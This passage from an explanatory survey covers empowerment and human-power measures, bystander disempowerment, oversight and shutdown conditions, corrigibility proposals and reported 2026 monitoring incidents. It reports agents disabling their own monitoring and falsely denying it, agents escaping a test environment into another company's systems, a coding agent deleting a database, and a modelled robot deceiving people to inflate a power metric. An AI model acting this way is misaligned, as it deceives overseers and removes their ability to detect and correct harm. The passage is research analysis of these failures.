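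Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect, because ⅓ is more than ⅙, and by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate. If both have correct beliefs, one therefore cooperates and the other defects. But if the robot makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate. Their chances become ¾ and ¾ instead of 1 and ⅓, which raises the robot's measure of human power and so gives it a reason to deceive them both.

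Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts. This would discourage that lie, if the robot can tell what people believe. It would not cover false beliefs about other things, such as what the robot has done to their files. Non-obstruction, applied to each person separately, would count the deception against the robot, because the person who would certainly have succeeded now has only a ¾ chance.

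The measure can also make an agent restrict people's irreversible choices. In another example from the 2025 paper, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person's score is 100 while awake and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, it hands over the pill only if it estimates that the chance of the person taking it at any step is less than about one in a million. Few people would object to that, but similar reasoning applies to any choice that permanently reduces what someone can do, whatever their reasons for making it.

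## Measuring people's influence, and who loses it when an assistant serves someone else

The measures in the previous section need a set of possible goals and a prediction of how people would pursue each one. Empowerment doesn't need the goals because it measures only how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Researchers have since trained assistants to increase the empowerment of the people they help and, more recently, have measured how much empowerment bystanders lose when an assistant helps someone else.

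### Influence in bits

Empowerment is a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the person's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state some steps later. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did.

Suppose a clerk in the records office has two buttons, one for the old format and one for the new, and presses each half the time. Before she presses, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the records' final format. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of it, so her influence is 1 bit. If the agent converts everything to the new format whichever button she presses, there is no uncertainty to remove, and her influence is 0 bits.

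The result also depends on how often she uses each button. Klyubin and his colleagues took the highest result over all the ways a person might choose, which engineers call the channel capacity. Many later experiments instead use effective empowerment, the mutual information for one way of behaving, usually the way the person actually behaves.

| The clerk's buttons | Maximum | Effective |
|---|---|---|
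| Both work, and she uses them equally | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both work, but she chooses the old format only one time in 100 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| She uses them equally, but one press in ten has the opposite effect | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both lead to the new format | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The second row is a problem for anyone who wants to protect recovery. People seldom undo things, so effective empowerment gives an undo button almost no value. An assistant trained to increase effective empowerment would therefore lose little by removing the button. The maximum gives the button its full value, but it would do so even if the clerk didn't know the button was there.

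Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate the difference with a hiker. The hiker maximizes potential empowerment, their name for the maximum, by climbing to the peak, where many trails begin. Walking down different trails on different days maximizes effective empowerment. They prove that, in a world with a finite number of states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new task if the task is equally likely to point in any direction. If some kinds of task are more likely than others, a state can have high empowerment and offer no such ability. Recovery tasks are uneven in this way, because people usually want one particular thing back.

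### Influence over the wrong things

Suppose someone swaps the labels on the clerk's two buttons. Her influence is still 1 bit, because her choice still determines the format, but until she notices the swap she always gets the format she didn't want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a version of this for a related measure, how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Rewiring the world so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome leaves that measure unchanged.

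They also show that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer to give people influence over things they don't care about. If the office agent maximizes empowerment and can offer the clerk either a working restore button or a choice of 1,024 fonts, it will offer the fonts, because they add 10 bits of empowerment and the button adds only 1.

Individual power, the measure based on attainable goals, does imply a minimum level of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can derive this minimum because if someone can reliably attain many different goals, their actions must be affecting what happens. In their simulations, the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

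Channel capacity also ignores human error. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many options to offer a person. If it maximizes channel capacity, it offers as many as it can. If it maximizes individual power, it stops at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β describes how reliably the person picks the option they want and ζ is the exponent from the formula for individual power. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, that is about 19 options. Beyond that number, the person loses more from additional mistakes than they gain from additional choice.

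### Assistants that try to empower people

Empowerment is attractive because it lets an assistant help without guessing what someone wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a gridworld where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and an assistant can move the blocks. It compared an assistant that maximized the person's empowerment with others that tried to infer the person's goal.

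With the person trapped in the centre, the goal-inferring assistant succeeded in all 100 trials when one of its two candidate goals was right. It succeeded in 55% of trials when the right goal was missing from its list, and in 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. It sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither moved again. The empowering assistant always succeeded, but the person took an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.6 under correct goal inference.

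Du and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot. Adding an empowerment bonus to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. True empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so the bonus was the variance in where the lander ended up over ten random simulated flights. This variance measures how controllable the craft is, but not whether the person or the copilot is controlling it. Participants' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their own control over the side thrusters, which most of them thought was worthwhile. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, so the craft never landed.

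Measuring influence over too short a period can also make an assistant obstructive. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) trained a helper to increase the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. This measure is simpler to estimate than empowerment, and equals its effective form if nothing happens by chance. In one gridworld, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader could reach few places from inside the corridor. With a longer horizon and more weight on the future, the helper stayed out of the way.

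In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) made the approach work in larger worlds by estimating effective empowerment with neural networks. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game in which an assistant passes ingredients to a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward people can expect. One assumption is that the person could eventually reach every state from where they start, so the result does not cover someone who has already lost an option for good.

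Myers and colleagues acknowledge that an empowering assistant, like an agent that protects reversibility, might discourage a family from having a child because a child would limit their freedom to travel.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Each keystroke of predictable code carries little information, so a programmer loses little influence if the assistant types it. They therefore trained the assistant to complete the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. With a simulated programmer, the success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher than with a conventionally trained assistant.

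Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to about 20 words or word fragments. They preferred the new one 78% of the time and accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's. The new assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, which may explain some of the preference. The method uses the predictability of a person's choices to set an upper limit on their influence. This works for routine code, but a decision can be predictable and still matter. Someone who refuses 99 of 100 requests to delete a folder is very predictable, but would still want to be asked about the hundredth.

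Researchers can also measure the agent's own empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that a language model agent's empowerment correlates strongly with how well it performs in text games, web browsing and tool use. The paper suggests that people monitoring an agent could use unusually empowering actions to find the pivotal moments in its work.

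### Measuring a bystander's loss

In nearly all these experiments, the assistant deals with one person. Myers and colleagues note that designers have to decide whom to empower, and that someone could reverse the sign of the reward to make an assistant that weakens an opponent.

An assistant can reduce other people's influence without anyone intending it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that tries only to help its user while a bystander shares the same space. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet.

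To measure the bystander's loss, they add up the bystander's empowerment over time:

J_B(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · E_B(Sₜ; π) ]

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

E_B(Sₜ; π) is the bystander's effective empowerment in the state at time t when the assistant follows policy π. The outer E averages over chance, and γ is again a discount factor. π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant in the same world. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above 0.

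Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which this happens. Some of the assistant's actions increase the user's long-run empowerment and reduce the bystander's by at least some amount δ. Suppose the trained assistant takes a total of η more of these actions over time than the reference assistant would. The bystander ends up with less empowerment if η · δ is greater than everything the bystander gains from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, three extra actions that each take away 0.5 bits outweigh a gain of 1 bit.

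This follows almost directly from the condition, which already compares the bystander's total losses with the total gains. The proof doesn't use the size of the user's gain. The theorem describes what to look for, but measuring how often assistants behave this way requires experiments.

### Four hundred small grids

The revised version of the paper tests 400 randomly generated layouts of 5 by 5 squares. The user and the bystander each walk by the shortest path to a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. Boxes and walls block the way. The assistant has one of four levels of ability, with 100 layouts for each. Yang and colleagues trained it either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach the current goal. These are the shares of layouts in which it disempowered the bystander:

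| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without being on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is far too large for that in the last two. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the difference in those last two rows must come from what the assistant was trained to do.

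A more capable assistant did not always disempower the bystander more often. When an assistant trained on the user's empowerment could move any box, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user, so it had less need to use one that hurt the bystander. It also no longer had a body that could get in the way, as it did in some of the layouts they examined. In one, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it.

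The ability to freeze the bystander had very different effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with getting the user to the goal. The other assistant's reward was calculated on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. The researchers did not test these explanations separately. If the explanations are right, the low rate of 27% depends on a simplification in the reward, and a more realistic model of the bystander might bring the incentive back.

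Using a random assistant as the baseline affects what counts as a loss. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves it because doing so wouldn't help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. Whether an assistant owes a trapped bystander help is a fair question, but it is separate from whether the assistant took something away.

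The definition also counts even a small loss. If the experiments apply it literally, an assistant that left the bystander better off as often as worse off would score about 50%, and four of the eight rates in the table are close to that. Where the rate is 27%, the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant in almost three quarters of the layouts. The strongest evidence of harm is therefore the 96% rate, which comes from an assistant that could paralyse people.

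The layouts are not typical of anything outside the experiment either. The program that generates them starts the user where boxes can trap them, so that the assistant has something to do. The simulated people never learn to avoid the assistant or complain about it. Evidence from real use mostly concerns the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, reports a meaningful potential for disempowerment, but leaves the question of users disempowering *other* users to future work.

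### Reachable, but only through someone else

Yang and colleagues argue that empowerment can reveal losses that reachability misses. A person may still be able to reach a state, but only because someone else provides the access.

Suppose the clerk used to decide whether a file was in her folder or in the archive. The agent now moves it back and forth on its own schedule and ignores her requests. If she waits, the file will certainly be in each place at some point during the day. With no discount for delay, both states are as reachable for her as before, so relative reachability shows no loss even if we compute it for her instead of the agent. But nothing she does affects where the file is, so her empowerment has fallen from 1 bit to 0.

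This advantage matters for recovery, because someone who can only wait for a problem to be fixed is worse off than someone who can fix it. Part of the loss would show up at a deadline, because the file might not be in the right place when she needs it.

However, empowerment doesn't detect every kind of dependence. In another of Franzmeyer and colleagues' gridworlds, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. As long as the helper stays there, the leader can choose which room it ends up in. Its empowerment is high if the calculation assumes that the helper will stay, even though the helper could shut the door at any time. Individual power has the same weakness.

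The grid experiments don't test the argument directly because of how they estimate empowerment. For each possible first move, the program simulates two further steps in which everyone, including the assistant, moves at random, then records where the person is standing. The estimate therefore measures how much one move affects a person's position two moves later. Because the simulated moves are random, the trained assistant can affect the estimate only through the situations it creates beforehand. The estimate also leaves out anything that takes longer than three steps, which would include almost any repair in an office.

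The random moves are needed because the simulated people follow a route planner, which normally takes the same step in the same situation. Their actual behaviour therefore involves almost no choice, and its mutual information with later states would be close to 0 whatever the assistant did.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

One remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. Across all 106, it significantly raised the bystander's reward and significantly lowered the user's.

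The remedy helped in only about half the cases, and it left the user worse off. In one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant. The researchers also point out that the assistant has to know what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

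A plain sum also lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. Suppose converting the records raises a manager's individual power from 3 bits to 5, while the clerk's falls from 1.58 to 0.01, as it did in the earlier example when the agent didn't help. The total rises from 4.58 to 5.01 bits, so an assistant that maximizes the sum converts the records.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that prevents this:

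P = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξ · Iₕ)

Iₕ is the individual power of person h, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. Each person's term in the sum is large when they have little power and shrinks towards 0 as they gain more. When ξ is 2, the conversion reduces P from 2.98 to 0.02, because the clerk's term grows from 0.11 to 0.99 and the manager's term was already small.

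The formula again follows from a list of requirements. The result must not depend on which person has which amount of power, and adding a person with unlimited power must change nothing. Delaying everyone's goals equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, must count as an improvement. With some technical conditions, these requirements imply that each person's contribution is −2^(−ξI), up to a constant factor. The logarithm then converts the total back into bits.

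The value of ξ determines how well the formula protects a person's last bit, which is the difference between having two certain options and having one. Suppose four people have 1 bit each and ξ is 2. Each contributes ¼, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1. The other three always contribute something, however powerful they become, so the sum stays above 1, P stays below 0, and no gain to them can make up for the fourth person's loss.

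The protection holds against k others who start with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone should have certain minimal rights. But the protection is weak in larger groups. With ξ = 2, it holds against three others, but four can offset the loss if each rises above 2 bits. With a hundred others, each needs to rise only from 1 bit to about 1.02. Protecting one person against a hundred would require a ξ of about 6.7, so a designer would need to know roughly how many people the agent affects before choosing ξ.

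The formula also does little to protect bystanders who have plenty of power. With ξ at 2, an assistant may cut a bystander from 10 bits to 5, which is like going from 1,024 certain options to 32, to raise its user from 1 bit to 1.01. This may be a fair way to distribute power, but the bystander still can't get back what the assistant took. Because the formula must not depend on who is who, the assistant's buyer counts for no more than anyone else, which may make the assistant hard to sell.

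The sum includes only the people in the program's model, whatever the value of ξ. If an agent changes the sister's flight without registering that the booking also covers her brother, his loss doesn't reduce P.

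## Whether people can notice, intervene and correct in time

An agent that leaves someone out of its model can't protect that person's goals or influence, so somebody has to notice the harm and have it corrected. This oversight can work even if the agent doesn't know what people want, but people need to find out what the agent did while there is still time to change it.

### Between a change and its correction

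Somebody must learn of the change, understand it, decide what to do, and reach a control that works. The correction must then take effect before the harm becomes permanent. In the records office, each of these steps can fail while the agent could still restore every file:

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Learn of the change | The agent announces the conversion in a mailbox that nobody reads |
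| Understand it | The notice lists 4,000 converted files but not the fact that the auditor can't open them |
| Decide | The clerk and the manager each assume the other will deal with it |
| Reach a working control | Only one employee may order a restoration, and she is on leave |
| Take effect in time | The restoration finishes an hour after the deadline |

If each of the five steps has a 0.9 probability of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the probability that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Making any one step perfectly reliable raises it only to 0.66. The delays also add up. If the staff take a day and a half to notice the conversion, a day to understand it, a day to agree on a response and half a day to find someone with permission, they have one of their five days left. In that day, the agent would succeed with probability 0.99, but staff working alone would succeed with probability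 0.02.

People may not decide to intervene even when the problem is easy to notice and easy to stop. In *The Law of Stop*, legal scholar Perez (2026) describes a man in Massachusetts who fell at the bottom of an escalator and whose clothing caught in the steps. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez argues that a stop button is not enough, and that laws and organizations also have to settle who may stop a machine, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

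For the same study, two language models classified about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people usually lacked the legal authority to stop harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and the technical means to stop physical harms and incidents involving AI agents. The database records harm that happened, so it probably misses many cases where someone stepped in early enough, and the 80% doesn't measure how often oversight fails in general.

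As Turner noted, speed can defeat oversight even if the agent never resists. Suppose an agent sends 100 letters a minute and an employee takes ten minutes to spot a mistake and stop the agent. By then, 1,000 wrong letters have gone out. An agent ten times as fast would have sent 10,000, even if it obeyed the order to stop just as promptly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that several agents may interact at such speeds, and that slowing them down for human review removes part of the reason for using them.

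How much time people have to notice and correct a mistake depends on both the agent and how a company sets it up. Wang and colleagues contrast a journalist whose chatbot declared its love for him with a company founder whose coding agent deleted a database. The journalist could close the window at any point, but the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. They conclude that the same model doing the same task can fail in different ways, depending on how much it does between points where a person is involved.

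### When people believe the wrong thing

An agent can prevent people from noticing a problem by affecting what they believe, even if it does nothing permanent. Klassen and colleagues call these effects *epistemic side effects*. An agent can create a false belief by saying something untrue or by doing something that people misinterpret. It can also make a true belief false by changing something nobody is watching. For example, if an agent changes records that office staff checked last week, the staff have no reason to check them again today.

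In one kitchen experiment, a sign warns people that the floor is wet, and the robot's shortest route knocks it over. A simulated person then comes in, sees no warning, slips and loses 10 points. The robot loses 2 points if it goes around the sign. A robot that considered only its own reward knocked the sign over, and so did one that considered the person's reward but assumed the person could see everything. The sign could easily be stood up again, so the harm came from what the person believed while it was down.

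The robot that went around the sign used a modified version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' reward. When it finishes in state s′, it receives

γ · α₂ · E[ V(h, s′) ]

This is the average form described earlier, except that the person's prospects V now also depend on h, everything they have observed so far. People's actions depend on h, and their outcomes depend on both h and s′.

This reward penalizes a false belief only if that belief lowers the person's expected score. It can also favour keeping people ignorant. In another experiment, a person who sees expired food in an open cupboard would eat it and fall ill, so the robot closes the cupboard. Hiding the food is harmless in a kitchen, but an overseer should worry about an agent that has a reason to hide information whenever it predicts that people will respond badly to it.

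### Vigilance, obedience and caution

Carey and Everitt work out what has to be true of both the agent and the person for oversight to prevent harm. In their model, the agent acts, the person either asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the agent then responds. H = 0 means the person asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 means the agent and any subagents it has created shut down. U is how well things turn out for the person, with 0 as neutral, and U₍S=0₎ is how well things would turn out if the agent shut down at that point.

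An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P( S = 0 | do(H = 0) ) = 1. If the person asks for a shutdown, it happens. The "do" means that this holds for any request, including one the agent did not expect.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever E[U | what they know] < E[U₍S=0₎ | what they know]. The agent must behave in a way that makes certain of this, for example by not deceiving them.
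- Caution: E[U₍S=0₎] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off than neutral.

Together, these conditions guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent carries it out, so the result is U₍S=0₎. If the agent continues, the person can expect a result at least as good as shutdown would bring. In both cases, E[U] is at least E[U₍S=0₎], which is at least 0 by the caution condition.

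Obedience and vigilance are not enough in the records office example. Suppose the staff lose 10 points if the auditor doesn't get the records in time. After the agent converts the records, the staff have a 0.06 chance of recovery if they shut it down, so their expected loss is 9.4. If they keep it running and ask for its help, their chance is 0.54 and their expected loss is 4.6, so a well-informed employee would keep it running. The agent has deceived nobody and would shut down if asked, yet it has made itself indispensable. Caution rules this out because U₍S=0₎ depends on what people can do without the agent.

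But caution only constrains the average outcome. An agent could leave the office 1 point better off after 95% of shutdowns and 10 points worse off after the other 5%, and still pass with an average of 0.45. The guarantee also depends on vigilance never failing. If people miss a necessary shutdown with probability q, and each miss makes things at most L points worse than shutdown would have, then by the same argument the guarantee weakens to E[U] ≥ −qL. Missing one shutdown in a hundred is tolerable when L is 10, but not when L is a million.

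Carey and Everitt also relate these conditions to Turner's idea of non-obstruction, which means that people could still pursue other goals they might have had. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's goals and behaviour that preserves their vigilance. If the agent might disobey even one request, they construct a hypothetical person for whom that disobedience is arbitrarily harmful.

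Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction is weaker than Turner's in a way that matters for recovery. Turner compares switching the agent on with leaving it off, while Carey and Everitt compare letting it continue with shutting it down after it has already acted. The agent that converted the records obstructs the staff in Turner's sense, but it doesn't necessarily do so in Carey and Everitt's, because once the records are in the new format, the staff are better off with the agent than without it. The theorem doesn't require caution, so it allows an agent that people can't shut down without making themselves worse off.

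An agent could also shut itself down when it should, without being told to. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment and prove that, combined with caution, it gives the same guarantee on E[U] without constant supervision. But it doesn't keep people in control. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wanted, and disobeys the manipulated instruction. The user gets the right result if the chatbot has judged correctly, but a user who only wants it to obey is worse off than if it had shut down.

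These conditions are hard to build into a real system. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the person, and a designer who could specify that could tell the agent to pursue it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations. To support vigilance, an agent could explain the consequences of its plans, or AI advisers could debate them. To encourage caution, designers could use attainable utility preservation or reward the agent for being able to carry out future tasks. In their usual form, though, both methods measure what the agent could do while it is running, whereas caution concerns how people fare once it is off.

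### Stopping the agent and repairing the world

Caution is necessary because switching off an agent doesn't undo what it has done and may not stop what it has started. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI told to paint a car pink, which builds tiny machines that copy themselves and do the painting. Pressing the shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines may carry on.

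He contrasts this with an *abortable* plan, which people can end at any time with very little lasting effect on the world. The AI designs the machines from the start so that an abort instruction makes all of them, including the copies, destroy themselves. In the records office, the agent could keep every original file until the auditor has accepted the records, and give the staff a command that cancels the conversion without the agent's help. This would greatly improve the staff's chance of recovery while hardly changing the agent's return probability.

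Even an ordinary stop command can fail without the person noticing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tests harnesses, the programs that connect a language model to its tools. In one test, someone interrupted a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to completion. A person who believed the report would have had no reason to check for damage.

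*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping a record of everything an agent has started, stored where the agent can't alter it. A separate controller can then cancel running and scheduled work, withdraw the agent's access, and check that nothing remains. The order matters because stopping the agent may trigger further activity, and an essential service may need a replacement before the agent stops. Even a perfectly coordinated shutdown reaches only what the operator still controls, so it can't retrieve information that has already gone to another organization.

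*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stopping a component may not stop the process it belongs to, especially once other people and systems have acted on the component's output.

Repair is a separate problem, which *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines as planning a route from a harmful state to a safe one in which the harm has been undone or reduced as far as possible. The agent has to choose both which safe state to aim for and how to get there. To study repair by itself, the paper assumes that something else has already identified the state as harmful. In the office, somebody would first have to notice the conversion.

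### Making correction a goal in itself

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a corrigible agent should tolerate or help with attempts to correct it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and make sure that any agents it creates are also corrigible. Later work often requires less. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires that, in specified circumstances, an agent doesn't try to prevent shutdown requests. It doesn't cover honesty or the repair of safety measures. It allows the agent to encourage people to shut it down if its own actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

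By contrast, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an agent whose only goal is to strengthen the ability of designated people, its principals, to understand, guide, correct and control it. The agent would follow their other instructions because commands are one way they control it. It would ask for advice before doing anything irreversible or ambiguous.

In one of their examples, such an agent finds a refrigerator door open. If the agent closes the door and its principal wanted it open, the principal can reopen it and let the food warm up later. If the agent leaves the door open and the principal wanted it closed, the food spoils and nobody can correct the error. The agent therefore closes the door and tells the principal, in case there was an urgent reason for leaving it open. It compares what the principal could correct in each case, rather than what it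 could undo itself.

In another example, a principal orders the agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired tins to a food bank instead. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the agent pursued something other than its principal's control. Outsiders' interests therefore affect what the agent does only if the principal takes them into account. The proposal also recommends technical limits, which no principal could override, on harmful actions. But an agent whose only goal is its principal's control would have no reason of its own to respect those limits, so something else would have to enforce them.

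Potham and Harms present a research plan, without proofs or experimental results. They suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, since an agent that wants people to correct it would also help them fix flaws in its corrigibility. They propose testing whether corrigibility survives as models become larger. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why this is a hard test to pass. A highly capable corrigible agent would have to accept constraints that it could overcome, and getting it to do so willingly is the original alignment problem.

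Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in 2026, offers a design with proofs. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅:

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off |
| U₂, access to the switch | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as it would be if the agent did nothing, lower otherwise |
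| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if a set of extra goals is unaffected, down to −1 |
| U₅, the task | ordinary reward, between −B and B |

The weights decrease down the list, with gaps large enough that success at the task can never outweigh a safety violation. With B at 1, for example, the weights could be 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the deference score by 2, which lowers the total by 68 points. It could add at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 points on truthfulness, impact and the task, and nothing on access to the switch, where waiting already earns the full score, so the agent waits.

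Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent following any optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. The proof assumes that the agent maximizes exactly these scores. Keeping the scores separate matters because Nayebi also proves that no single ordinary reward function can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every world of a certain broad class.

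For longer tasks, with learned scores and imperfect planning, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin has to exceed 2Bₘₐₓ · γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and Bₘₐₓ is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for low impact can't be larger than α₄, while Bₘₐₓ is more than four times α₄ because the other three safety weights are larger. The margin can therefore be large enough only if γ is below 1/9, which means a reward one step away must count for less than a ninth of an immediate one.

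With γ that low, the limit on the probability of failure is also very loose. Over ten rounds, it multiplies the agent's errors, measured against the safety margins, by more than 400 million. The theorem therefore provides little assurance about a task that lasts five days, though this doesn't mean that such an agent would misbehave.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. An agent can wait for approval every time and still do harm, because people approve the wrong things. To guarantee a benefit in a single round, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution as Carey and Everitt define them, but Carey and Everitt require the agent to *ensure* that people are vigilant. The term for access to the switch likewise measures whether pressing it would work, not whether anyone would know to press it.

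### Monitoring in 2026

The vigilance these proofs require is becoming harder to achieve. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in October. In each, an agent took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of its own work. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

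An agent may be able to switch monitoring back on in a moment, so a check of its return probability might show no problem, even though people would have missed whatever happened while monitoring was off. The false denial matters just as much, because notice from the agent helps the office staff only if they can believe it.

Two incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, but the UK AI Security Institute has looked for a wider trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses the institute's pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. In December, the researchers reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so they are relying more on monitoring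 even as it becomes less dependable.

### An overseer who loses nothing

Even perfect oversight protects only the people whose interests the overseer takes into account. Suppose the conversion saves the office manager work worth 1 point to her, but a customer loses 10 points because he can no longer get a copy of his file. The manager knows this but cares only about her own work. If U measures only her interests, the agent can be obedient and cautious and she can be fully vigilant, so Carey and Everitt's guarantee holds even though the customer loses 10 points. If U includes his loss, she is no longer vigilant, because she lets the agent continue when she should stop it.

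An overseer who cares about the harm an agent does may still not know about it. In July 2026, according to Perez, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later. Hugging Face had the skill and authority to defend its own systems, which most bystanders lack. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and had no way to intervene.

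Affected people could be allowed to stop the agent themselves, as anyone may stop an escalator, though Perez points out that a sudden stop can injure the riders and that anyone can press the button without good reason. Stops can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

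Perez proposes giving people several places from which to stop an agent, giving authorities and independent evaluators access to the evidence, and planning how to contain and repair the damage when a stop fails. Existing rules offer little of this. Of forty AI governance documents Perez examined, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume.

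A narrower power might work better for bystanders than a general stop button. The customer could have the right to pause changes to his own file while the agent kept working on everyone else's. He would still need to hear about the conversion before the office deletes the original.

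## Undo in software agents

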